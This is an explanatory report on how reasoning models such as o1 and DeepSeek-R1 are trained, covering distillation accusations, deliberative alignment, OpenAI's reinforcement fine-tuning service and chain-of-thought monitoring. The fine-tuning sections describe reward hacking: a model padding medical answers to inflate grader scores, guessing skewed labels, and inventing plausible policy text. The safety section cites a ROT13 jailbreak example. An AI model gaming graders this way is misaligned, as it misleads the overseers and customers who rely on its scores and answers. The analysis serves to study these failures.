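The allegation that DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models dates from January 2025. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They alleged that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024, aimed partly at reasoning, to produce training data for R1 and its chat model V3. They also called DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

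The public evidence is weaker. According to Just Security, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. If so, someone collected outputs at the right time, but how they used them is not established. The agencies' account lists 12 American models and the kinds of skill DeepSeek supposedly copied from them, but it includes no samples or records that an outsider could check.

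At least eight of the 12 models on that list came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Claude 3.7, for example, came out that February and GPT-5 that August. These models could have contributed to later versions, since DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, but the agencies do not distinguish between versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original, but neither writes the long reasoning traces that o1 introduced, and o1 is not on the list.

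During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication" in an article by a *Nature* reporter that *Scientific American* republished.

However, the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, not other kinds of text or other companies' models. Most of the skills on the agencies' list involve other kinds of text, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions. DeepSeek could have copied such text and still have told the referees the truth.

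R1-Zero's results suggest that R1 did not need copied reasoning for its mathematical ability. Determining whether DeepSeek used any would require its training data or the American companies' records, and neither is public.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities* breaks the total down into over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

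DeepSeek's share was therefore about 1 per cent, but its effect may not have been small, since it still amounted to 150 times as many examples as the s1 set. Some of DeepSeek's requests reportedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would make Claude a source of rewards for RL as well as of text to imitate.

Also in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs for training, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*.

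Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic's count had grown to nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns to distill Claude. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on 30 September. OpenAI had counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, but these were attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, not successes.

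A month later, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carried a Reuters story about a report that new models from both companies had benefited from distilling Astra. DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, only weeks after Astra came out. Fine-tuning on traces can be quick, so the timing is compatible with the claim but isn't evidence for it.

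All of these figures come from the companies that made the accusations. They measure how much the accused allegedly collected, but give little indication of how much it improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. The US agencies make a much stronger claim, calling distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy.

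China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a spokesperson as calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accusing Washington of a double standard. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on the outputs of Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)).

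In its reply, the ministry defends the practice more than it disputes particular facts, and its defense has some merit. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard in the industry and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia distilled its recent Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the American institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that AI companies generally do this.

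The disputed cases are those in which the stronger model's developer did not permit the copying. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had judged such copying a breach of their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. OpenAI tightened its terms on 20 November 2026. They now forbid using its models or their outputs to write training data, set tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data for a model meant to replace its own. This covers the materials for both SFT and RL.

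The companies have also made hidden reasoning harder to obtain. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2 per cent of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99 per cent. The defences also affect honest customers, since developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation can lose the model's later reasoning and then pay for it to reason again.

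## What OpenAI has disclosed about training the o1 line

OpenAI has published much less about training o1 than DeepSeek has about R1. The company has confirmed that it used large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought. It has not said what it rewarded, or whether it fine-tuned the model on written reasoning before RL. It has described only one part of the training step by step, deliberative alignment, which teaches safety rules through SFT on chains of thought, followed by RL.

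### The announcement of o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that RL had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one was failing. Accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of RL and with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI plotted both trends against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size means multiplying the compute.

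The table gives results for one answer per problem, except on Codeforces, where OpenAI simulated contests with up to ten submissions per problem.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH (%) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Physics (%) | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Biology (%) | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human competitors) | 11 | 62 | 89 |

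The main text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent, but the appendix gives 9.3 per cent with one answer and 13.4 per cent with a majority vote over 64 answers. o1's gain over GPT-4o is very large whichever figure is right.

o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics but fewer than 8 in biology. Human trainers who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. R1-Zero's gains were also concentrated in subjects with checkable answers. OpenAI may therefore have relied on similar rewards, although long calculations would help more in physics than in biology whatever the reward was.

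OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It wrote many candidate programs, and the system chose which to submit using the public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting candidates at random would have averaged 156 points. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

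OpenAI therefore had a learned model that could score solutions, and it also used a learned scoring function to rank AIME answers. It has not said whether it used a learned scorer as a reward during training. The announcement also omits the training questions, the RL algorithm and any earlier SFT on reasoning traces. OpenAI calls the training "highly data-efficient" but doesn't say whether "data" means questions, tokens or human labels.

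### System cards and the gpt-oss models

OpenAI publishes a system card with its major models, a document mainly about risks and safety tests. In the card for o1, OpenAI attributes the model's chain-of-thought reasoning to large-scale RL, according to Friedland (2024), who writes a newsletter for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2025) used much the same wording for o3-mini.

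The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) briefly lists the sources of the training data: the public internet, partner organisations, and material that users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This list covers all of the training, so the trainers may have written reasoning, questions, ratings or something else. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the same passage and gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

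The o3 card mentions one use of supervision. OpenAI generated examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and supervised the models to follow the higher-priority source. The card doesn't say whether these examples included chains of thought. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI reports increasing RL compute by another order of magnitude but gives no starting figure.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them with RL techniques similar to those used for o3, on problems from programming, mathematics, science and other subjects. It also trained them to search the web, run Python and call functions supplied by developers.

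According to the gpt-oss card, users can select one of three reasoning levels with a short instruction such as "Reasoning: low", and OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains of thought at higher levels. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME at the low level, 80.4 per cent at medium and 95.8 per cent at high.

Outsiders can read these models' full chains of thought, which OpenAI does not show for o1 or o3, but they cannot see the training data or the reward. In the section on pre-training, OpenAI reports 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger model but gives no separate figure for RL. The table compares what the two companies have disclosed about training for reasoning.

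| Item | OpenAI's o1 line and gpt-oss | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Large-scale RL on chains of thought | SFT and RL in four alternating stages |
| Reward for reasoning tasks | Not disclosed | Rule-based checks, mainly of the final answer |
| Questions | Broad subjects, for gpt-oss only | Number of questions in each subject |
| RL algorithm | Not disclosed | GRPO |
| SFT on reasoning traces before the main RL | Not disclosed | Thousands of traces |
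| Compute for RL | A tenfold increase for o3, from an unknown amount | Processor-hours for R1-Zero and R1 |

### How deliberative alignment works

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The company's summary, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), states that it used the method for its o-series models. It has these steps:

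1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no data related to safety.
2. It gives a reasoning model a safety-related request, together with the rules for that category of request, and collects the chain of thought and the answer.
3. A reward model that can also see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI filters them by score.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.
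5. It then applies RL, with the same reward model scoring new answers against the rules.

The loss in the fourth step can be written as

loss = − log π(z, a | x), with (z, a) sampled from π₁(· | s, x) and then filtered

Here x is the request, s the rules, z the chain of thought and a the answer. π₁ is the model that writes the examples, and π is the model in training. π₁ is given the rules when it writes an example, but π is trained on the example without them. To predict the example well, π has to learn the relevant rules and recall them.

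This is a form of distillation in which the teacher's main advantage is extra text in its prompt. For example, a model might cite the right rule in 90 per cent of its attempts when the rules are in its prompt, and in 5 per cent when they are not. Fine-tuning it on the attempts made with the rules raises the 5 per cent figure towards 90 per cent, so the rules no longer have to be in every prompt.

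OpenAI contrasts deliberative alignment with earlier methods such as RL from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses AI feedback. In those methods, people or models use the rules to judge answers, but the model in training learns only from the judgements and has to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment also needs no human-written answers or chains of thought, although people still write the rules.

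In one example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find the owner. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notices the attempt to get around the rules, finds the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

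OpenAI describes the training as a mixture of process and outcome supervision. SFT trains the model on the reasoning as well as the answer. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, explains that in the RL stage the reward model receives the request and the answer but not the chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* likewise describes selection based on the content of the reasoning as happening only in the SFT stage. These accounts only partly fit OpenAI's September 2024 statement that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought.

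### What the safety results measure

OpenAI had already published safety scores for o1-preview. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and borderline requests, 93.4 per cent of o1-preview's responses were safe, compared with 71.4 per cent of GPT-4o's. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. o1-preview also complied more often with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (97.6 per cent against 92.4 per cent on the XSTest benchmark), so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything suspicious.

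GPT-4o differs from o1-preview in much more than its safety training, so these scores do not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. They also do not show how much SFT and RL each contributed.

*STAR-1* (2025) provides some evidence about SFT alone. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, used GPT-4o to sort requests into the categories, and gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy to reason about. They selected 1,000 of the results for training. SFT on these improved reasoning models' safety scores by an average of 40 per cent on four tests and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1 per cent. So SFT on traces that reason about rules can have a large effect without an RL stage, at least in the open models tested. The result doesn't show how much RL added in o1.

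OpenAI writes that SFT gives the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning" and that RL then teaches it to use its chain of thought more effectively. This is close to the role of cold-start data. But the model could already reason at length before this SFT began, so o1's general reasoning ability cannot have come from the safety traces.

### What OpenAI's researchers have said

OpenAI's researchers have given more detail in talks and interviews. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo recalled getting better answers from GPT-3 in 2021 by asking it to think first, an early form of chain-of-thought prompting. This prompting was unreliable, and the models could not reason for long. Parascandolo said that examples of longer thought processes were hard to find because people do not usually write down their inner monologue. For o1, OpenAI solved this by having the model develop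 its own way of reasoning through RL. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky said at the same event that the model's ability to correct errors and try several strategies emerged during RL.

El-Kishky showed a trace in which o1 decodes a cipher. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" (letters 15 and 25) means T (letter 20). The model counts letters, considers anagrams and tries simple substitutions before it finds the rule.

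Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* gives a similar account. Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack. The team then tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and these abilities appeared "almost emergently". Lightman had previously led OpenAI's work on marking individual reasoning steps. He said that a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics than any of the company's earlier specialised systems, and that it backtracked in a way he had not expected from a language model.

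Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* quotes OpenAI's most direct comment on human examples. OpenAI says that human-written thought processes are the obvious material for training a reasoning model, but that a model trained with RL on its own chains of thought can do even better. According to OpenAI, this discovery was when it became clear that the method would scale.

These accounts agree, and they make it unlikely that OpenAI taught o1 to backtrack mainly through written examples. But the researchers did not say which model the RL started from. Backtracking could have emerged during RL, as they said, even if a short round of SFT came first. They were also discussing a product whose details OpenAI wanted to protect. Brown compared hiding o1's chain of thought to keeping a leading model's parameters private.

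### Four hypotheses about the training

Before DeepSeek released R1, outsiders trying to understand o1 had only OpenAI's announcement, its researchers' remarks and a few sample traces. Sasha Rush, a professor whose lecture is discussed in Interconnects, grouped the possible explanations into four categories. The table compares each with later evidence.

| Hypothesis | How it would work | Later evidence |
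|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that a verifier finds correct | R1-Zero reached a similar AIME score with RL on checkable answers |
| Process rewards | A second model scores the individual steps | OpenAI had built such models, but DeepSeek found that they added too little in large-scale RL |
| Search | The system explores many partial solutions and trains the model on the best | DeepSeek tried this and could not make the model keep improving |
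| Learning to correct | Developers write or assemble traces in which mistakes are followed by corrections | OpenAI's researchers say that self-correction emerged, and reflective phrases also became more common in R1-Zero during RL |

Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* favoured the explanation that o1 used process rewards in training and a simple search when answering. A later Interconnects article argues that RL on measurable outcomes could explain o1 without either.

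OpenAI's chart of accuracy against thinking time was one objection to the simpler explanation, because making it seemed to require a way to control how much the model searched. Interconnects suggested that a developer could instead sample many answers to each problem, group them by length and calculate the accuracy of each group. The later gpt-oss models are more direct evidence against the objection, because a few words in the prompt change the length of their reasoning, and accuracy rises steadily with that length. OpenAI could have made the o1 chart in some other way, but a chart of this kind is no longer evidence for search.

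The later article also includes a guess, still unconfirmed, that when o1 failed to solve a problem, other language models found where its reasoning went wrong and wrote a next step for it to continue from. R1-Zero did well without such help, so o1 may not have needed it either.

Lambert now lists o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to succeed with RL on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek documented its rewards, but that OpenAI used verifiable rewards for o1 is still an inference, though a strong one. R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, but similar results cannot confirm the inference because different training methods can produce models of about the same quality.

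### Did o1 learn from human-written reasoning?

A week after the release, Friedland reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning. Friedland linked this to a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, evidently the one on marking reasoning steps, but in that work a model wrote the solutions and people marked them. The paper shows that OpenAI had paid for many human judgements of reasoning, which would suit process rewards better than SFT on human-written traces.

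Showing that o1 had a human-written cold start would require evidence that experts wrote long chains of thought and that OpenAI used them for SFT before o1's main round of RL. Evidence that OpenAI pays experts would not be enough, because experts can do many jobs besides writing out their reasoning. For o1, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions so that it could compare their scores with the model's. Experts can also write new questions, supply reference answers for a verifier or grade a model's work.

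### Whether o1 had a cold start

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it gave o1 a cold start. It has confirmed supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought only for safety training, which began with a model that could already reason.

There are also reasons to suspect an earlier round of SFT. A few thousand traces cost little compared with a large RL run, and the traces OpenAI published are in readable English, unlike many of R1-Zero's. But OpenAI chose which traces to publish, and a model trained on different data from R1-Zero's might not have mixed languages anyway. A reward for clear or consistent language could also have produced readable traces without SFT.

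The gpt-oss models put their reasoning and answers in separate labelled channels. This is also weak evidence that OpenAI taught the format by example, because R1-Zero learned a simpler version from a prompt template and a formatting reward.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that o1 could have been trained without a cold start, because it had none and still scored slightly above o1's reported result on the 2024 AIME. This shows only that a strong enough base model can reach that score without a cold start. OpenAI may still have used one for convenience or readability, as DeepSeek did with R1.

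If OpenAI used cold-start reasoning traces to train the o1 line, models probably wrote most of them. OpenAI used models to generate its safety traces, and its researchers considered written records of human thought scarce and less effective than reasoning developed through RL.

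## Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service for customers

OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewarded o1, but in May 2025 it began letting verified organisations apply RL to a later reasoning model, o4-mini, using their own rewards. According to the launch announcement, *Fine-tuning updates*, this was the first time customers could fine-tune any of OpenAI's reasoning models. A test programme had begun in December 2024. OpenAI is now closing the service.

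### What the customer supplies

A customer uploads prompts, usually with reference answers, and defines a grader. The platform then trains the model with RL, repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them with the grader and updating its weights. OpenAI does not name the RL algorithm.

Microsoft, which sells the same kind of training on its own cloud, shows how RFT data differ from SFT data (Microsoft, 2026). For the question "What is the capital of France?", an SFT example ends with "Paris" as the response the model should learn to write. The RFT version ends with the question, and "Paris" goes in a separate field for the grader.

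The customer never writes a reasoning trace, whereas in cold-start SFT the developer chooses the reasoning that the model imitates. In reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini writes its own reasoning, and the score of the final answer determines whether training reinforces it. The customer sees only a summary of this reasoning and the number of tokens. As a reply in the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* points out, customers cannot train OpenAI's reasoning models on reasoning they have constructed themselves, so rewarding answers is the available alternative.

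The service could not combine SFT with RL, so customers could not give the model a cold start. If o4-mini never solved a customer's task, the customer had to make the task easier or give up.

A grader can be a text comparison, a Python program or another language model with written marking instructions. Customers can also combine several graders in an arithmetic formula. In Microsoft's version, a Python grader has no network access and must finish within two minutes.

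OpenAI recommends starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, and allows up to 50,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a sample log from its guide, one step of a small 20-step job took about 12 minutes and covered roughly 500 answers, averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each. At the launch price of $100 per hour of training, 20 such steps would cost about $400, plus the charge for any model grader.

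### Scoring a security questionnaire

OpenAI's main example is a model that answers customers' questions about the security policy of a fictional company, Copernicus. Each answer has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A text comparison gives the label 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the policy and a reference explanation. The reward is

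R = 0.5 · label + 0.5 · explanation

Suppose the question is whether Copernicus complies with GDPR, the European data protection law. Under the marking instructions, the explanation "Yes, Copernicus follows GDPR standards" scores 0.75 because it omits where to find the compliance documents. The whole answer scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 with the correct label, "yes", and 0.375 with the wrong one.

Another question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". The table pairs possible labels with explanations that OpenAI scores in its marking instructions. The last column shows the result if the customer multiplied the two scores instead of adding them.

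| Label | Explanation | Explanation score | Reward | Label × explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review | Stored data is encrypted; someone must confirm encryption in transit | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Needs review | All data is protected with encryption | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Stored data is encrypted; someone must confirm encryption in transit | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Yes | Data is encrypted both in transit and at rest | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
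| No | Data is not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third answer's label is "yes", which contradicts its explanation that someone must check. The model grader receives only the explanation, so it cannot detect the contradiction. The average reward of the five answers is 0.475. If the platform compares each answer's reward with this average, as GRPO does, training would slightly reinforce the contradictory answer.

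### How a model could exploit this grader

A model can earn half the reward by choosing the correct label, without writing a useful explanation. In OpenAI's six sample questions, the correct label is "yes" four times, "needs review" twice and "no" never. A model that always answered "yes" would average 0.33 from the labels. OpenAI warns against such skewed data and recommends balancing the labels or giving rare ones more weight.

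The model can also take a shortcut in its explanations. OpenAI's sample prompts contain only the question, while the policy appears only in the model grader's instructions. Unless the customer adds the policy to the prompts, the model has to infer it from the scores. Many companies have similar security policies, so plausible stock phrases would often score well. Training could then teach the model to invent policy details that sound right, which is dangerous in a document that customers rely on.

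Small differences in how the grader compares text also matter. OpenAI's example requires an exact match, while Microsoft's documentation also lists a looser comparison that passes any output containing the reference text. A model that wrote "yes, no, needs review" would pass that check on every question.

Multiplying the scores removes the reward for a good explanation when the label is wrong, much as multiplying accuracy and formatting did for Aryabhata 2. But more answers then score zero, so a weak model has less to learn from. Multiplying also doesn't prevent stock phrases, because an answer can have the right label and an invented explanation.

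### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists tasks that early customers found suitable, such as assigning medical codes, tax analysis and writing code that must pass tests. OpenAI sets four main conditions for a suitable task, and each follows from how the training works.

**Experts must agree on the answer.** The grader treats the reference answer as correct. If two experts label similar questions differently, the grader will reward an answer on one question and mark the same answer wrong on the other. The two updates then partly cancel out, and the model may learn the habits of whoever wrote the references.

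The model learns nothing from sampled answers that all get the same score, so OpenAI prefers scores that allow partial credit over pass-or-fail scores. When every sampled answer has the right label, the model can still learn from differences in how their explanations score.

The model must already succeed sometimes, because otherwise RL has nothing to reinforce. OpenAI advises customers to test the model first and continue only if its score falls between the minimum and maximum possible scores. An average in that range can still be misleading if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest.

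Reinforcement fine-tuning needs tasks whose answers are hard to guess, because lucky guesses reinforce faulty reasoning. A random guess is right a third of the time with three labels, but only about 8 per cent of the time with 12. OpenAI suggests dividing broad categories into narrower ones or asking for a short written answer.

The advice on gradual scores conflicts somewhat with the need to prevent reward hacking. Partial credit makes learning easier, but it also gives the model more ways to gain points without getting the answer right. Microsoft recommends using the simplest grader that works, and a model grader only when fixed rules are not enough, advice that OpenAI's medical example supports.

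### A medical example and its three graders

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains o4-mini to answer questions about medical cases with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or a drug. OpenAI used 100 questions for training and another 100 for testing, and tried three graders in turn.

The first grader compared the wording of the answer with the reference and gave a small bonus for an exact match. Before training, o4-mini averaged about 0.58 on the training questions. OpenAI took a score of around 0.6 as a strong sign that RFT could help. But in the first of three test runs, only 16 of the 100 answers earned full marks, so most of the average came from partial credit. Some of that credit went to wrong answers. "Hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 against the reference "pituitary adenoma", a different condition, because the two terms share many letters. When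 OpenAI trained with this grader, the reward did not improve.

The second grader was GPT-4.1, which added up points for an exact match, a clinical synonym, a disease in the same family and overlapping words. Scores then rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points because the model being trained had begun to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans, not because its medical answers had improved. Where the reference was "aspirin", the model wrote an answer that began "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin". The prompt had asked for exactly one phrase, but the grader did not enforce this, so each addition was another chance to match something in the marking instructions.

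For the third grader, OpenAI sorted answers into six levels of clinical similarity and reduced the weight of the wording:

score = 0.9 · clinical similarity + 0.1 · similarity of wording − penalty

The penalty for omitting an important qualifier, such as "acute", is 0.05. OpenAI also added examples of good and bad answers, but one breaks this rule by giving "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis". The missing "acute" should have reduced the score to 0.793. Even a carefully revised grader can therefore give conflicting instructions to the model that applies it.

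Training with this grader raised the average score on the 100 test questions from about 0.67 to 0.72, over three runs of each model. The gain is modest, and the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores. OpenAI had checked the grader using o3, another of its models, and says a real project should use medical experts instead. The result shows that the model learned to score higher with this grader on new questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model's medical judgement improved.

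A separate test set does not solve the problem of a model exploiting its grader if the same grader scores that set, because padding answers can raise the score on new questions too. The platform keeps the three versions of the model with the highest test-set reward, which may be the ones that exploit the grader best. Microsoft suggests looking for scores that improve while the answers get visibly worse, which requires someone to read the answers during training.

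### Reported gains and independent use

The best-known results come from customers. OpenAI reports that Accordance, which took part in the test programme, improved performance on tax and accounting tasks by 40 per cent. Microsoft reports a 30 per cent improvement for DraftWise, a legal technology company. Neither announcement gives the size of the test, a comparison with SFT or a better prompt, or the starting score, so a 40 per cent increase could mean a rise from 50 to 70 per cent or from 10 to 14. OpenAI and Microsoft were also promoting a service they sell, so the figures show that some customers were satisfied but not how much RFT usually helps.

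The service also let outside researchers choose the reward for a capable closed reasoning model and see what it learned, which they could not otherwise do. They could write almost any grader within the service's limits and continue RL on a model they had already trained. Researchers can use this to study reward hacking, for instance, without having the processors needed to train such a model themselves.

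Each training example had to be a single exchange, so researchers could not train the model through a long conversation or repeated interaction with an environment. People could not act as graders, and model graders had to come from OpenAI. An account could normally run at most four jobs a day. Even a job with only 14 training prompts took about two hours, mostly for preparation and safety checks.

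Those checks covered 13 categories of harmful output, and OpenAI blocked a model from use if it failed too often in any of them. This precaution is sensible for a commercial service, but it could obstruct research that deliberately trains a model to misbehave.

One small independent trial used the service to train o4-mini to write jokes. A model grader scored each joke for humour and for relevance to a given topic, and the reward was the product of the two scores. After training on 300 topics, the reward had risen only slightly, and the jokes had become crowded lists of references to the topic. One joke about machine ethics named six ethical frameworks in a single sentence. The relevance score seems to have encouraged these lists. The run had not quite finished, and humour is a poor fit for OpenAI's first condition, so the trial provides little evidence about tasks with clear answers.

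### How OpenAI is closing the service

OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, including SFT. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, except the last. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI later brought that date forward from 6 January 2027.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
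| 2 July 2026 | Customers who have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions |
| 15 December 2026 | Remaining customers can no longer create self-serve training jobs |

The October date matters most for RFT because OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports it. Customers therefore had no model left to train with RFT after that date, although other fine-tuning continued. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the date was unchanged as of 7 October. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns.

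Customers also lost the models they had already trained. OpenAI had promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it deprecated their base models. It defines a model as deprecated once it announces the model's retirement, which it did for o4-mini in April, before making the promise. Digital Matters notes that fine-tuned models nevertheless kept working until the shutdown date. A customer can reuse the prompts and the ideas behind a grader elsewhere but has to pay for the training again.

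Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's explanation to developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, prompts are now cheaper and faster, and fewer customers need fine-tuning. This is a good reason to stop using SFT to teach a format, but it is less convincing for RFT, which OpenAI recommended for difficult reasoning. In the medical example, better prompts had not produced a meaningful improvement. A stronger model may still make the extra training unnecessary, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of its newer models with an o4-mini trained with RFT.

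Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, an AI monitoring company, who sees a split in the market. A few specialised companies, such as the makers of the programming tools Cursor and Devin, train models with RL more than ever. Most others improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

### Where similar training is still available

Microsoft's service is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's. In April 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced the closure, Microsoft expanded RFT on o4-mini to more than a dozen regions and added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. Its May documentation listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview. A job pauses when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then use the latest version of the model or pay to continue training.

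Microsoft also supports some fine-tuned models after OpenAI retires the originals. In February 2026, it announced that existing customers could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026). Neither is a reasoning model, so this does not guarantee the same treatment for o4-mini.

Sawers lists Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock as other closed models with managed fine-tuning. That term includes SFT, so a customer who wants RL with a custom grader would need to check that the service offers it.

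Open-weight models give customers more control. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, runs the training platform Tinker. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), developers supply their own data and scoring criteria, and Tinker manages the processors. In a test on investment analysis, the company's new model, Inkling 2 Small, needed 75 RL steps to match what its predecessor achieved in 200, and finished with a higher score. Because the company tested its own model, the result carries about as much weight as the gains reported by OpenAI's customers.

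A developer with enough processors can also run the training without a service, using published code such as DAPO's. This takes more engineering, but the developer can read the full reasoning traces, add a cold start and keep the trained model as long as it is useful.

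## How these training choices affect the readability and monitoring of reasoning

A developer who can read a model's full reasoning can see how the model earned its score, including when it used methods the grader should not have rewarded. This makes the chain of thought useful for oversight, as long as the text has some connection to what produced the answer. SFT and RL both change the text and can weaken that connection without making the text harder to read.

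### What overseers look for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an overseer can also examine a system's actions and outputs, but these alone can be ambiguous. A program that uses a trick to pass its tests may look like any other program, but the reasoning the model produced before writing it may describe the trick explicitly.
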